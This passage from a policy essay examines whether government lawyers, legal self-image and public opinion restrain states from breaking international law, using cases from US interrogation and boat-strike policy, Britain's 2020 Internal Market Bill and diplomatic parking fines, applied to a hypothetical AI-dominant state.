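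That autumn the Senate voted 90 to 9 for a proposal by John McCain, a Republican who had been tortured as a prisoner in Vietnam. It became part of the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005, which limited military interrogators to the methods in the Army's field manual and banned cruel treatment of anyone in American custody. In 2006 the Supreme Court held that the basic protections of the Geneva Conventions covered captured members of al-Qaeda, and within days the Pentagon ordered its forces to comply.

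Goldsmith's claim that the 2005 act ended harsh interrogations is roughly right for the military but overstates the act's effect on the CIA. In 2007 OLC approved six methods for the agency, including prolonged sleep deprivation, and the programme formally ended only when Obama took office in 2009.

Legal objections therefore did restrain a government that had already decided to go ahead, but only after more than three years. The lawyers had the evidence and the arguments, but they also needed the support of powerful members of the president's own party, who might not have given it without the photographs.

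### The order and the dismissals of 2025

Soon after returning to office, Trump limited government lawyers' freedom to interpret the law. Executive Order 14215, which he signed on 18 February 2025, made his and the attorney general's opinions on the law "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". Employees need permission to present a different interpretation as the position of the United States.

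Presidents already had the final say, so the order claimed little new power, but it took back a task that earlier presidents had left to others. Maurer imagines the president ordering commandos to kidnap the teenage daughter of a Mexican drug lord to make her father surrender. He thinks that, under the order, the attorney general could stop a military lawyer from advising the commander to refuse just by declaring the kidnapping lawful. He may overstate what the order requires. Its wording covers interpretations that an official advances as the government's position, which arguably leaves a lawyer free to warn a commander in private. The order also cannot bind a court that later tries the commander.

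A rule like this matters because having many reviewers is useful only if they can reach different conclusions. As an invented example, suppose five offices review an order, and each has a 40% chance of spotting and reporting a serious legal problem. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. If all five must follow one office at the top, the chance falls to 40%, and it falls further if the president chose that office's lawyers for their loyalty. Real offices are never fully independent because they share information and training, but the rule would still remove much of the benefit of having so many.

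Days after Trump signed the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. He also replaced the officer temporarily filling the Navy's post, which had been vacant since late 2024. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding the Role of America’s Military Lawyers* (2026) describes the Army and Air Force dismissals as without cause, though Hegseth explained that he did not want lawyers who might become "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief".

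The Army's top lawyer had questioned the legality of some of Trump's policies before Hegseth fired him, according to CNN reporting summarised by Just Security. The law that Congress passed after the interrogation dispute gave him little protection, because it forbids interference with a military lawyer's advice but does not protect the lawyer from being fired.

Hegseth also changed how the Pentagon chooses its top lawyers. The new heads for the Army and the Air Force came from the reserves instead of, as usual, from active-duty career officers. The Senate confirmed all the replacements by voice vote without hearings. Congress responded to the dismissals with a law requiring the secretary to give it a reason when he fires a service's top lawyer. Goldsmith considers the law very weak. Most of the career deputies to the Pentagon's general counsel have also left, and political appointees, whom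 the administration can easily dismiss, have taken at least some of their posts.

The Bush administration's lawyers also had an expansive view of presidential power, but Rumsfeld let his military lawyers stay after he overrode them, so they were available when Congress wanted to know what had happened. An official who sees colleagues lose their posts has less reason to write a critical memo, and Congress may then have no such memo to find.

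### The boat strikes

The September 2025 strike was the first of many. By 30 November 2026 the military had disclosed 73 strikes in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026), which cites an Associated Press toll of at least 246 deaths. CBS News' *4 killed in U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean* had counted 69 strikes by 20 September. If the two counts are comparable, the campaign slowed considerably in the autumn, though neither report attributes the slowdown to legal objections.

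Some lawyers did object. Goldsmith cites press reports that the top lawyer at Southern Command raised legal concerns and that senior officials, including some at OLC, overruled the lawyer. The head of Southern Command, Admiral Alvin Holsey, retired two years early, reportedly in part because he disagreed with the strikes. These accounts come from unnamed officials, and the administration has not published OLC's opinion, so the exact objections are not public.

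The president had already settled the question that Maurer thinks should have come first. According to The New York Times, Trump determined that certain cartels were armed groups whose drug smuggling amounted to an armed attack, which put the United States in an armed conflict with them. OLC's opinion reportedly relied on this determination. Goldsmith finds the opinion unpersuasive as law but points out that it binds everyone in the executive branch. A military lawyer who has to accept that there is a war loses much of the case against the strikes.

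Routine legal consultation continued during the US boat strikes. After the first strike on 2 September left survivors, Admiral Frank Bradley asked for advice from Colonel Cara Hamaguchi, the top lawyer at the Joint Special Operations Command, before he ordered a second strike that killed them, as Turse (2025) reports in *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly*. This resembles the decoupling of form from conduct that Goodman and Jinks describe, since a commander can consult a lawyer at every step of an operation even if nobody present is allowed to question its legal basis.

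Military lawyers may sometimes not be consulted at all. *Hegseth memo calls for sweeping, open-ended review of Pentagon's legal system* (Defense One, 2026) includes an account from Steve Lepper, a retired Air Force lawyer. Serving colleagues had told him that the administration was not asking for their views on the legal opinions behind the boat strikes and the war with Iran, and that the Office of Legal Counsel was writing most of the opinions and handing them down to military lawyers to carry out. This is second-hand, and Lepper belongs to a group of former military lawyers who have criticised the administration. If it is accurate, it exposes another gap in the law protecting military lawyers, which forbids interference with their advice but cannot ensure that a president seeks it.

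Officials still seem to fear the law. OLC's opinion on the boat strikes reportedly contains a long section on how officials and troops could defend themselves if a prosecutor charged them over the killings. The last OLC opinion Goldsmith remembers with such a section was the interrogation opinion of August 2002. He expects the Pentagon asked for the section, since an agency confident that the strikes were legal would hardly need one. He is also confident that many career lawyers still make sure the military uses its remaining discretion lawfully. So legal review may still constrain small decisions about how to carry out an operation, even though it failed to stop the boat strikes.

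### The Pentagon's reviews of its lawyers

In 2026 Hegseth turned to the legal offices themselves. Each service has uniformed lawyers and a separate civilian general counsel. In the Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), a memo of 11 March, he gave the services 45 days to report on how they divide the work and six months to make any changes. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

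The administration argues that the two kinds of office duplicate each other's work and slow commanders down. *Hegseth calls for assessment, alignment of DOW legal functions, operations* (Olay, 2026), a Pentagon news story, quotes Hegseth's complaint that "bloated, duplicative" legal offices had kept military lawyers away from commanders in the field, "where seconds and minutes count". He said he wanted independent advice that enables decisive action instead of "endless process or turf wars".

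The memo is fairly mild, though critics feared that the review would severely weaken legal oversight. It recommends giving property, procurement and similar matters to civilian lawyers, and it leaves military operations and the law of armed conflict with uniformed lawyers. It also requires every recommendation to preserve military lawyers' statutory independence. If the services followed the memo exactly, a military lawyer would have no less say over a strike than before.

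The administration's own conduct weakens its complaint about misused lawyers. Hegseth said military lawyers were sometimes stuck doing civilian work, but Defense One reports that in Trump's first year back in office the administration approved more than 600 of them to serve temporarily as immigration judges. It later lent dozens more to federal prosecutors. In June 2026 Republican lawmakers removed a provision that would have limited such assignments (Novelly, 2026, *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs*). A milder proposal from members of both parties would have Congress's auditors study how the assignments affect readiness and morale (Novelly, 2026, *Congress wants answers on Pentagon’s use of military lawyers in civilian jobs*).

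On 8 May Hegseth ordered a broader review by a standing panel under the Pentagon's general counsel, Earl Matthews, who had come from the White House. Hegseth said it was "not about tearing anything down", and Deseret News reports that the panel will compare military justice with the Justice Department and the best state systems. Hegseth had disbanded an earlier review body in 2025. Military Times (2026) describes it as an independent panel of 13 experts that reported to Congress and had delivered a 238-page study of military law at the end of 2024. The new panel reports to Hegseth, so Congress has lost a source of information that the secretary didn't control.

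The argument from elected control is more serious than the one about duplication. Voters choose the president but not the lawyers at OLC or Southern Command, so a lawyer who blocks a lawful policy out of excessive caution frustrates the voters' choice. Perez raised a similar worry about the experts who run treaties. The argument is a good reason to let the president settle questions on which the law is really unclear, but it does not justify much more, because the limits that the lawyers apply also come from elected officials. Congress wrote the law that protects military lawyers' advice, and the Senate approved the Geneva Conventions.

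Senior lawyers have continued to leave. In July 2026 Rutledge of ProPublica reported that Brigadier General Eric Widmar, legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was retiring nearly a year before the end of his term. He told her he was leaving for personal reasons, after two years of living apart from his wife.

The State Department's legal adviser, Brock Dahl, told colleagues on 2 December 2026 that he would resign by the end of the month, according to *State Department sees high-level departures before Democrats take control of Congress* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by 95.5 WSB. The Senate had confirmed him only in June. *US State Department’s top lawyer Brock Dahl resigns amid wave of exits* (2026), an Al Jazeera story reprinted by Dominican Republic Post, adds that his deputy, Sean Mirski, is also leaving and that the department gave no reasons. The resignation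 therefore doesn't show that Dahl was protesting the strikes, or anything else about his views. His departure leaves the government without its main adviser on international law just before Congress begins to investigate its foreign policy.

### What the lawyers' influence depends on

Legal review restrains a leader as long as the leader is willing to leave legal questions to lawyers. If the leader stops doing so, the lawyers need to be hard to remove from their posts, or to have allies in Congress or the courts who can force the leader to heed their advice.

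| What the lawyers needed | Interrogations, 2002–2006 | Boat strikes, 2025–2026 | Role of foreign pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader who delegates | Rumsfeld heard objections but followed OLC | Trump decided personally that there was an armed conflict | small |
| Secure posts | the objectors stayed | Hegseth replaced the top lawyers before the strikes began | none |
| Outside backing | Congress legislated and the Supreme Court ruled | Congress did not stop the strikes | indirect, through the damage from Abu Ghraib |

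Delegation is the weakest of these supports because a president can end it with a signature. It lasted for decades mainly because presidents found it useful, and Trump apparently did not.

Custom protected the lawyers' posts more than law did. An experienced operational lawyer takes many years to train, but a leader who wants approval for a decision he has already made can replace one with someone less experienced. If one office writes all the important opinions, he can also do without many of the lawyers elsewhere. AI systems that can draft those opinions would make those other lawyers even easier to bypass.

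Outside backing was the most important factor in the interrogation dispute, and it has been largely missing since 2025. Goldsmith thinks judges cannot review the boat strikes, which leaves Congress as the remaining check. Only two Republicans supported a Senate resolution to stop the strikes, which failed in autumn 2025. Republicans then lost both houses in the November 2026 midterms, and Democrats will take control on 3 January 2027. Melissa Bert, a retired Coast Guard admiral, argues that a united Congress could end the strikes through the annual defence authorisation act (Bert, 2026, *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea*). But Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take two thirds of each house, so Democrats would need many Republican votes.

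A later president could also prosecute those responsible. Maurer's *How to Choose Which Military Members to Hold Accountable* (2026) discusses how a future administration might decide whom to charge. OLC probably included the section on defences in its opinion because of the risk of prosecution. But Trump could pardon everyone involved before he leaves office, and in his first term he pardoned soldiers convicted of war crimes.

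Foreign pressure played a modest part in all of this. It was strongest in the interrogation dispute, where military lawyers mentioned foreign courts and the safety of captured Americans, and Abu Ghraib hurt the United States abroad. It also appears in OLC's opinion on the American military operation in Venezuela, which, Goldsmith notes, reassured the troops who took part that nobody could extradite them. An AI-dominant state would have little reason to worry about extradition or allies who refuse to cooperate. Its lawyers could no longer use those arguments, but they could still raise domestic crimes, military discipline and honour.

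The larger problem is that legal review stopped restraining the boat strikes while other countries could still punish the United States. The country still needed allies and trade, and no AI lead protected it from retaliation. In the first section's inequality, the internal cost of a breach (*n*) fell while the external costs (*r* and *s*) stayed roughly the same. The AI-dominant state in that section's example had an internal cost of 3 and refused a minor breach worth 2. If a president lowered the internal cost to 1 by replacing the lawyers and deciding legal questions himself, the state would commit the minor breach too.

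## A state's image of itself as law-abiding

Presidents before Trump left legal questions to government lawyers partly because they found the advice useful. They may also have had the internal limit that Koh thinks Trump lacks. A president with such a limit may refuse to break the law because he sees himself, or the United States, as law-abiding.

Legal identity is a state's image of itself as law-abiding. It could matter a great deal in an AI-dominant state, because people can be ashamed of an act even when nobody can punish it.

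### Leaders, officials and voters

Legal identity can restrain a government in three ways, depending on who holds it. If leaders hold it, they would be ashamed to break a treaty, so they may reject a breach before anyone works out what the state would gain. If officials hold it, it can outlast any one minister. People who care about international law are more likely to apply for jobs in a foreign ministry's legal office, and senior lawyers there tend to promote colleagues who share their ideals. If voters hold it, even a cynical leader has reason to comply, because voters may turn against a government that makes their country a lawbreaker.

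International lawyers disagree about what makes a state see itself as law-abiding. Liberal theories trace this identity to the kind of state. In *International Law in a World of Liberal States* (1995), Anne-Marie Slaughter argued that liberal democracies deal with one another differently from other states because their courts are independent and their governments are used to legal limits. Koh objected that this treats identity as a fixed attribute. He thinks a country becomes law-abiding by repeatedly complying with the law, as South Africa did when it ended apartheid.

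The two theories predict different things when a government hostile to international law takes office. The table also includes a simpler possibility, that the leader's own self-image is what matters.

| Source of the identity | When a hostile leader takes office | After repeated breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal institutions | compliance continues while courts and elections work | little changes while the institutions last |
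| Repeated compliance (Koh) | compliance continues at first, out of habit | the identity weakens |
| The leader's own self-image | compliance can end at once | the next leader may restore it |

The United States in 2025 fits the last row best. Its courts and elections still worked, but its conduct abroad changed within months, faster than either theory would predict. In January 2026 Trump was also insisting that the United States take over Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a liberal democracy and an ally. The theories are not completely wrong, since American judges did block some measures, but neither the institutions nor the habits restrained the president much on matters he cared about.

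### What voters say in surveys

In 2008, the political scientist Michael Tomz tested whether people care that a policy is illegal. He described a policy to American voters and British members of Parliament, and told some of them, chosen at random, that it would break international law. Random assignment matters because people who already know about a treaty may differ from others in many ways. Those who were told the policy would break the law were considerably more likely to oppose it. Chilton and Tingley (2013), in *Why the Study of International Law Needs Experiments*, cite Tomz's description of his work as the first experimental analysis of treaty commitments.

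Many researchers have since used the same design. Chilton and Linos review these studies in *Preferences and Compliance with International Law* and find that legal arguments typically shift American opinion by 4 to 20 percentage points towards compliance.

| Policy | What respondents learned | Shift in American opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Torture of prisoners | it would break US legal commitments | about 6 points against |
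| Solitary confinement | treaties the US has signed prohibit it | 4 points against |
| Drone strikes | they break the laws of war or another state's sovereignty | 6–8 points against |
| Import restrictions | they break a trade agreement and would lead to a lawsuit | about 10 points against |
| Humanitarian intervention | the UN has approved it | roughly 20 points in favour |

Chilton's solitary confinement study is more convincing than its small effect suggests, because the comparison group received general information about human rights with no mention of international law. The 4-point effect is therefore what the legal argument added beyond a reminder that prisoners have rights.

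Shifts of this size matter most when opinion is closely divided. If a legal argument reduces support for a policy by 7 points, a policy that started at 54% loses its majority, while one that started at 70% keeps it. Voters must also care enough about the issue to change their vote, which the surveys seldom establish. Chilton and Linos add that results outside the United States are more mixed. In countries where international law is highly politicised, such as Israel and Turkey, legal arguments sometimes make people less willing to comply.

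It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from legal identity. Tomz connected his results to reputation, and people may oppose a breach because they expect other countries to trust theirs less. Another of Chilton's experiments gives a rough idea of how the motives combine. Arguments based on the laws of war moved opinion by 12 points, and adding that the other side had promised to follow the same rules raised the total to 16. An AI-dominant state would have little to gain from such a promise, so the extra 4 points would probably disappear. Some of the other 12 might disappear too, since respondents may have worried about retaliation without being prompted. Researchers could test this by telling some respondents that no other country could react.

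Putnam and Shapiro examined whether Americans would support sanctions against a foreign government that abused human rights, with Myanmar as their example. Mentioning international law affected support when the abuses were milder but not when they were severe. The law apparently matters less to people who already find an act appalling. Moral objections might therefore do more than legal identity to prevent the worst acts of an AI-dominant state. Legal identity might matter more for acts that seem harmless to most voters, such as secretly exceeding a limit on computing power.

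Governments also respond to accusations that they have broken the law. *Strategies of Contestation* (Morse and Pratt 2022) reports a May 2020 survey that asked 2,529 Americans to imagine that a future US government had violated a treaty on torture, trade or chemical weapons. Some respondents read no reply from the government. Others read that it had apologised or promised to do better, fired a low-level official, or rejected the criticism. When it rejected the criticism, it said that American interests came first or that the international body had no authority to judge the United States.

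All three kinds of reply gained the government more support than silence. An apology or a new promise reduced the share of respondents who expected another violation from over 60% to 45%. Rejecting the criticism made respondents think another violation was more likely, but it also raised by about 0.4 points, on a five-point scale, their belief that the government looks out for its citizens. Republicans and respondents with hawkish views gave the government less credit for being lawful. The government did best when the experts eventually found that it had complied.

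In the first section's inequality, the internal penalty for a breach, *n*, was zero or more, but among some voters it could be negative. If a president's supporters like to see him defy a foreign tribunal, and *n* is −1, he gains from a breach even when it brings the state nothing else. But Chilton and Linos note that several American studies found large shifts towards international law among Republicans. Perhaps many of them accept a legal argument until a leader they trust presents it as an attack on the country.

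### When breaking a norm promises an advantage

The surveys above mostly cover breaches with modest benefits. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested a much more tempting breach. They told Americans that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a laboratory in Syria, and that the United States could destroy it with conventional or nuclear weapons. The expected deaths were the same either way, and only the chance of success varied.

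| Chance that a conventional attack works | Chance that a nuclear attack works | Share preferring the nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | about 19% |
| 70% | 90% | about 39% |
| 45% | 90% | about 51% |

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and many scholars describe this restraint as a taboo. But about half of the respondents in the survey preferred the nuclear attack when it was twice as likely to work. Nuclear non-use is an imperfect test of legal identity, because no treaty the United States has joined completely bans using these weapons. Still, if people drop such a famous norm for a better chance of success, they would probably drop an obscure treaty rule for a large advantage in AI.

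In a later survey by Sagan and Valentino about a hypothetical war with Iran, most respondents approved of a nuclear attack on an Iranian city to save the lives of American soldiers. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery disputed that result. Their research found that Americans care deeply about protecting civilians, according to Carpenter's employer, the University of Massachusetts Amherst. OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump* points out that the invented news story in the original survey did not mention the Geneva Conventions, which politicians, charities and international organisations would all be discussing in a real crisis.

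This is a fair criticism of the survey as a forecast of public opinion, but it also shows how much the restraint depends on somebody raising the issue. If an operation is secret or takes only hours, voters cannot debate or react to it until it is over. An AI-dominant state might be able to disable another country's networks or weapons that quickly.

*A Matter of Principle* (Dill, Myers and Schubiger, 2025) found that Americans take a moral position on military intervention, with their support depending partly on whether the local population consents. This adds to the usual view that Americans support interventions that are cheap and likely to succeed. AI dominance would make many interventions both, so a restraint that does not depend on either would be valuable. But this restraint depends on consent, and a leader can claim that the local population welcomes his troops.

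### States that refused an American request

Surveys measure opinions, not how governments act under pressure. In 2002 the United States began asking other governments to promise not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court. Members of the court that agreed risked undermining a treaty they had only just accepted, but countries that refused could lose American military aid. US law exempted NATO members and some other allies from this penalty. In July 2003 the United States suspended military aid to 35 countries.

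The United States asked countries to agree not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court, and *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* (Judith Kelley, 2007) compares those that signed with those that refused. Members of the court with a strong rule of law at home were more likely to refuse. Kelley took this as evidence that some governments value keeping their word, apart from any support for the court itself. This self-image belongs to governments and the institutions around them, since most voters probably never heard of the request.

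The study is useful because the most powerful country in the world was paying governments to weaken a commitment, and many of them still refused. But countries with a strong rule of law also tend to be richer and need less aid. The EU was also pressing governments to refuse. Romania, which hoped to join the EU, signed an agreement with the United States in August 2002, but the EU objected and Romania never ratified it. Lawyers also disagreed about whether such agreements broke the court's founding treaty, because one of the treaty's articles allows some agreements of this kind.

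None of the countries that refused resembled an AI-dominant state, and the country closest to that position was the one asking for an exemption. Kelley's results suggest that legal identity can make a government give up money and annoy a powerful friend, but they do not show that it can make one give up power over others.

### The British bill of 2020

In September 2020, the British government admitted in advance that it intended to break international law, which few governments have done. Britain had left the EU that January under a withdrawal agreement that kept Northern Ireland within many EU trade rules, to avoid checks at its border with the Republic of Ireland. The Internal Market Bill would have let ministers override parts of this agreement, including rules on subsidies and paperwork for goods going from Northern Ireland to Great Britain.

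On 8 September Brandon Lewis, the Northern Ireland secretary, told the House of Commons that the bill would break international law "in a very specific and limited way". Jonathan Jones, the head of the Government Legal Department, resigned the same day, and Lord Keen, the government's law officer for Scotland, resigned eight days later. All five living former prime ministers criticised the plan, three of them from the governing Conservative Party.

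In a partial concession to Conservative rebels, the government agreed that ministers would need a Commons vote before using the new powers. The Commons passed the bill at the end of September. In November the House of Lords voted 433 to 165 to remove the first of the disputed clauses, and it removed the others too. The Commons restored them on 7 December. The next day the government reached a deal with the EU on how to apply the withdrawal agreement and announced that it would drop the clauses.

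Lawyers and legislators clearly had a strong enough legal identity that some gave up their posts over a technical breach. But the timing suggests that the deal with the EU ended the dispute, rather than their protests. The government had a large Commons majority and had just used it to restore the clauses.

The EU also had a lot of influence over Britain at the time. It had demanded that the government withdraw the clauses by the end of September, and began legal proceedings when the government did not. The two sides were still negotiating a trade agreement, without which tariffs would apply from 1 January. Leading members of the European Parliament said they would not approve an agreement if Britain broke the earlier treaty. Joe Biden, who won the American presidential election that November, had warned that a US trade deal depended on protecting peace in Northern Ireland.

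Even critics at home often warned of consequences abroad. Theresa May, the previous prime minister, asked how future partners could trust Britain to keep its agreements. She was appealing partly to national pride, but she was also warning about Britain's reputation, and an AI-dominant government could ignore that warning.

Without the EU, the government could probably have passed its bill eventually, because the House of Lords can usually delay a bill for only about a year. But that delay would have lasted well past 1 January, when the government wanted its powers. In the terms of the first section, domestic resistance (*n*) was large enough to slow the government down, but pressure from abroad (*r* and *s*) probably decided the outcome.

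The British case also shows how quickly a government's stated identity can change. In 2015 the ministerial code dropped its explicit reference to international law from ministers' duty to obey the law, and the Labour government that took office in 2024 restored it. Britain had the same courts and kind of elections throughout, so liberal theories do little to explain these changes. Koh could reply that Britain's habits produced the resistance in 2020 and helped restore the reference.

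### Keeping the self-image by changing the rule

The Johnson government tried again in June 2022, with a bill that would have overridden much more of the agreement on Northern Ireland. This time it invoked the doctrine of necessity instead of admitting to a breach. The doctrine can excuse a state from an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. Many international lawyers found the argument very weak, partly because the government had signed the agreement less than three years earlier. But no law officer resigned, and the bill did the government less political harm at home than the first one had, even though it would have done more damage to the treaty. A later government abandoned it in 2023 after reaching a new agreement with the EU.

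The main weakness of legal identity is that people who want to see their country as law-abiding can persist in a breach if they persuade themselves that it is legal. Howse and Teitel, in *Beyond Compliance*, criticise compliance research for assuming that a rule has a stable and agreed meaning, so that an observer need only check whether states follow it. They think interpretation largely determines what a rule does in practice. If so, a government that controls the interpretation can comply with almost any rule. The Reagan administration's reading of the ABM Treaty and the 2002 legal opinions on interrogation both let officials say that the United States was meeting its obligations.

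Morse and Pratt (2025), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, tested whether such arguments work on a foreign audience. In September 2024 they asked about 2,800 Americans to imagine that another country had been accused of invading its neighbour or imprisoning opposition groups. Its government either made no comment, denied the accusation, rejected the rule as obsolete, or admitted the act but pleaded special circumstances. In the invasion story, the government making this last plea said it had to defend itself against countries that harbour terrorists.

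Pleading special circumstances reduced respondents' willingness to punish the country the most, by 0.28 on Morse and Pratt's scale, compared with 0.16 for a denial. Rejecting the rule had no clear effect. Pleading special circumstances also had more than three times the effect of whether the country was a democracy. When a UN expert body contradicted the government, a denial no longer helped, but pleading special circumstances still did, though less. About 300 foreign policy officials from several countries reacted much like the public, though only around 2% of those invited took part.

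Together, the two Morse and Pratt surveys give reason to worry that AI dominance could encourage a government to reject international law openly instead of offering legal excuses. An ordinary government has reason to offer excuses because it needs to calm foreign audiences, who respond poorly to open rejection. A government that no longer fears foreign audiences has to persuade only its own voters, some of whom like open rejection.

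A simple extension of the first section's inequality shows how little persuasion an excuse needs. Suppose the internal cost of a breach is 3 if everyone sees it as illegal, and that it falls in proportion to the share of people who accept the government's excuse. Call that share *q*. An AI-dominant state commits a breach worth 2 when

3 × (1 − *q*) < 2,

which means that *q* has to exceed one third. The government can leave almost two thirds of its officials and voters unconvinced and still go ahead.

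Breaking some rules is much harder to excuse than breaking others. "Reasonable measures" can mean nearly anything, but a ban on training an AI system with more than a stated amount of computing power leaves less room for interpretation, as the twelve-mile limit did in the case of the Haitian boat. Negotiators who expect one side to become dominant could also give an independent body the final word on what the treaty means. The dominant state could still ignore that body, but its citizens would then find it harder to believe that their government was complying.

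A legal excuse is also some evidence that the identity still exists. Howse and Teitel argue that if all leaders know that states act only from self-interest, they have no reason to justify their actions to one another in legal terms, so they must be trying to persuade citizens, some of whom care about justice. Howse and Teitel also describe how Soviet bloc governments accepted human rights norms in the Helsinki Accord and then hardly followed them. The governments could no longer dismiss those norms as Western ideology, and dissidents used them to organise. This supports Goodman and Jinks's view that a hollow commitment can gain substance later, although the process took many years and the Soviet bloc also had serious economic problems.

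### "My own morality"

Donald Trump came closer than most leaders to openly rejecting international law in an interview with The New York Times on 7 January 2026. According to the newspaper's report, reprinted in The Irish Times as *‘I don’t need international law’* (2026), reporters asked whether anything limited his power around the world. "My own morality. My own mind," he replied. "It's the only thing that can stop me." IANS's *Trump says only his ‘morality’ limits his power* also quotes him as adding, "and that's very good".

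Trump gave the interview within hours of ordering the United States to leave dozens of international organisations, and a few days after American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He also said that the United States needed to own Greenland, although a 1951 treaty already allowed it to reopen military bases there. In his view, ownership gives a country things it cannot get from "just signing a document".

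But when reporters pressed Trump on whether his administration had to obey international law, he answered, "I do," and then said it depended on the definition. Chatham House's *President Trump may disregard international law* (2026) interprets this as a claim that he may decide for himself when the rules apply. It finds no ready legal justification for the intervention in Venezuela, the boat strikes or the attack on Iranian nuclear sites. It adds that rules would be pointless if every state could stop following them whenever its interests or its leader's moral feelings changed.

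Trump's answer both rejects international law and reinterprets it, and it does not rely on officials or voters to restrain him. The only remaining restraint is his own conscience. That has some value, since he also said he was not looking to hurt people. But other countries could not base an AI treaty on it, because nobody can inspect or enforce it and it will no longer restrain the government once he leaves office.

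The next day the Senate agreed to debate a resolution limiting the use of force in Venezuela, but the reaction at home was not mainly about law. Rand Paul, a Republican senator who supported the resolution, thought one reason for the vote might be Trump's remark that the United States could stay involved there for years. A long and expensive commitment would worry legislators whether or not it was legal. An AI-dominant state might avoid this objection by making its operations short and cheap.

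Trump's contempt for international law does not extend to law in general. *Trump has succeeded through the law* (Barzegar, 2026) is an interview about his second presidency with Samuel Moyn, a historian and law professor at Yale, conducted just before the midterm elections. The headline fits a president who has relied heavily on executive orders, emergency declarations and legal opinions. A leader can take pride in using his own country's law while caring little about other countries' rights.

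Many Americans separate obeying their own country's law from obeying international law. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that most Americans do not look to international institutions to validate what their government does, and that the Constitution determines whether a law is legitimate. Someone who holds this view can see the United States as fully law-abiding even when it breaks a treaty, if the president acted within his constitutional powers. Legal identity therefore keeps a state within international law only if the people who hold that identity count international law as law.

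### American and Chinese legal identity

Some American writers think legal identity makes their country a far more reliable treaty partner than China. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) claim in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States would mostly obey an AI treaty because "the rule of law generally stands behind the domestic enforcement of treaties". They expect Chinese leaders to sign the same treaty, make sure nobody in China obeys it, and benefit from American restraint.

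Their evidence for this is thin. To show how Beijing avoids its trade obligations, they cite an article about the decline of the American telecoms company Lucent. Their historical cases of cheating on arms control are Germany after the First World War and the Soviet Union. They say American institutions ruled out cheating while the Cold War treaties were in force. The ABM dispute partly supports them, because Congress held the Reagan administration to the treaty, but the president had tried to escape it. American law also does not make every treaty enforceable, as the case of the Mexican prisoners in Texas showed.

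China's leaders regularly present the country as a law-abiding state that defends the UN Charter and an international order centred on the UN. But in 2017 a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that the 1984 agreement with Britain on Hong Kong, which promised the territory 50 years of autonomy, was a historical document that no longer had practical significance. A 2023 Chinese law requires the government to carry out its treaties, but forbids doing so in ways that harm the country's sovereignty, security or public interest.

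China's record is also mixed. It has usually changed its rules after losing a case at the World Trade Organization, though its trading partners often complain that the underlying practice continues. It says it has kept its 1996 moratorium on nuclear tests. But in 2016 an international tribunal rejected its claim to historic rights over most of the South China Sea. China called the ruling null and void and kept the military bases it had built there. It said that the tribunal had no jurisdiction and that China was defending the law by refusing to accept the ruling.

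The United States had reacted similarly 30 years earlier. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and laying mines near the country's ports. The Reagan administration had already walked out of the case, arguing that the court had no jurisdiction, and it later vetoed a UN Security Council resolution calling for compliance. In 2022, when a World Trade Organization panel ruled against American steel tariffs, the Biden administration rejected the ruling and kept the tariffs. Both countries seem to accept judgments on ordinary trade much more readily than those on security.

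So the records do not show that one country keeps its treaties and the other cheats. Dodge and Hochberg have a stronger case about what happens inside each country. American judges can rule against the president, legislators can hold hearings, and newspapers can publish a leaked legal opinion. In China the Communist Party controls the courts and the press, and a citizen who accused the government of breaking a treaty could go to prison. Chinese officials may sincerely want their country to be a responsible great power, but they have few ways of holding their leaders to that ideal.

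This difference would matter more under AI dominance, when challenges from abroad no longer worked. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to move as fast as possible to stay ahead of its rivals in AI, including in weapons. If it succeeded completely, other countries would have to rely on the American institutions that Dodge and Hochberg praise to restrain a president free to choose his own definition of international law.

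## What happens to rule-keeping when punishment is absent

Until autumn 2002, a United Nations diplomat could park in front of a fire hydrant in Manhattan and ignore the ticket without legal consequences, because diplomatic immunity prevented the city from collecting the fine. Officials from most of the world's countries were living in the same small area under the same parking rules, which the city could not enforce against them.

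### Unpaid tickets at the United Nations

In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Fisman and Miguel (2007) used New York City's parking records on diplomats from 149 countries, about 1,700 people at any one time. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, these diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid and owed the city over $18 million. The most common offence was stopping in a loading zone, which usually meant blocking a driveway or shop entrance.

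Diplomats from different countries parked illegally at very different rates, which would not be expected if only punishment mattered. Kuwait's diplomats averaged 249 unpaid tickets each per year, Egypt's 141 and Chad's 126, while those from Norway, Sweden, Canada and Japan had almost none. Fisman and Miguel compared these figures with an index of corruption in each diplomat's home country. Moving from a country as corrupt as Nigeria to one as clean as Norway was associated with about 80% fewer unpaid tickets. The pattern held after they allowed for national income, region and officials' pay, and also for tickets from late at night and well away from the UN, when few diplomats can have been working.

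The raw correlation between corruption and unpaid tickets was only about 0.18, and there were many exceptions. Kuwait's diplomats left many tickets unpaid although the country scored as fairly clean, while diplomats from Colombia and Ecuador, which scored as fairly corrupt, left none. *Narrow Replication of Fisman and Miguel's (2007a) ‘Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement’* (Albergaria and Fávero, 2017) reanalysed the data with a method better suited to the many zeros and confirmed the original findings.

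In autumn 2002 the State Department let New York City remove the diplomatic plates from cars with several unpaid parking tickets, and the city punished 30 countries as a warning to the others. Unpaid tickets fell by about 98% almost at once. The average Egyptian diplomat went from 141 unpaid tickets a year to one every three years. Diplomats from corrupt countries still left more tickets unpaid than others did, but both groups now left very few.

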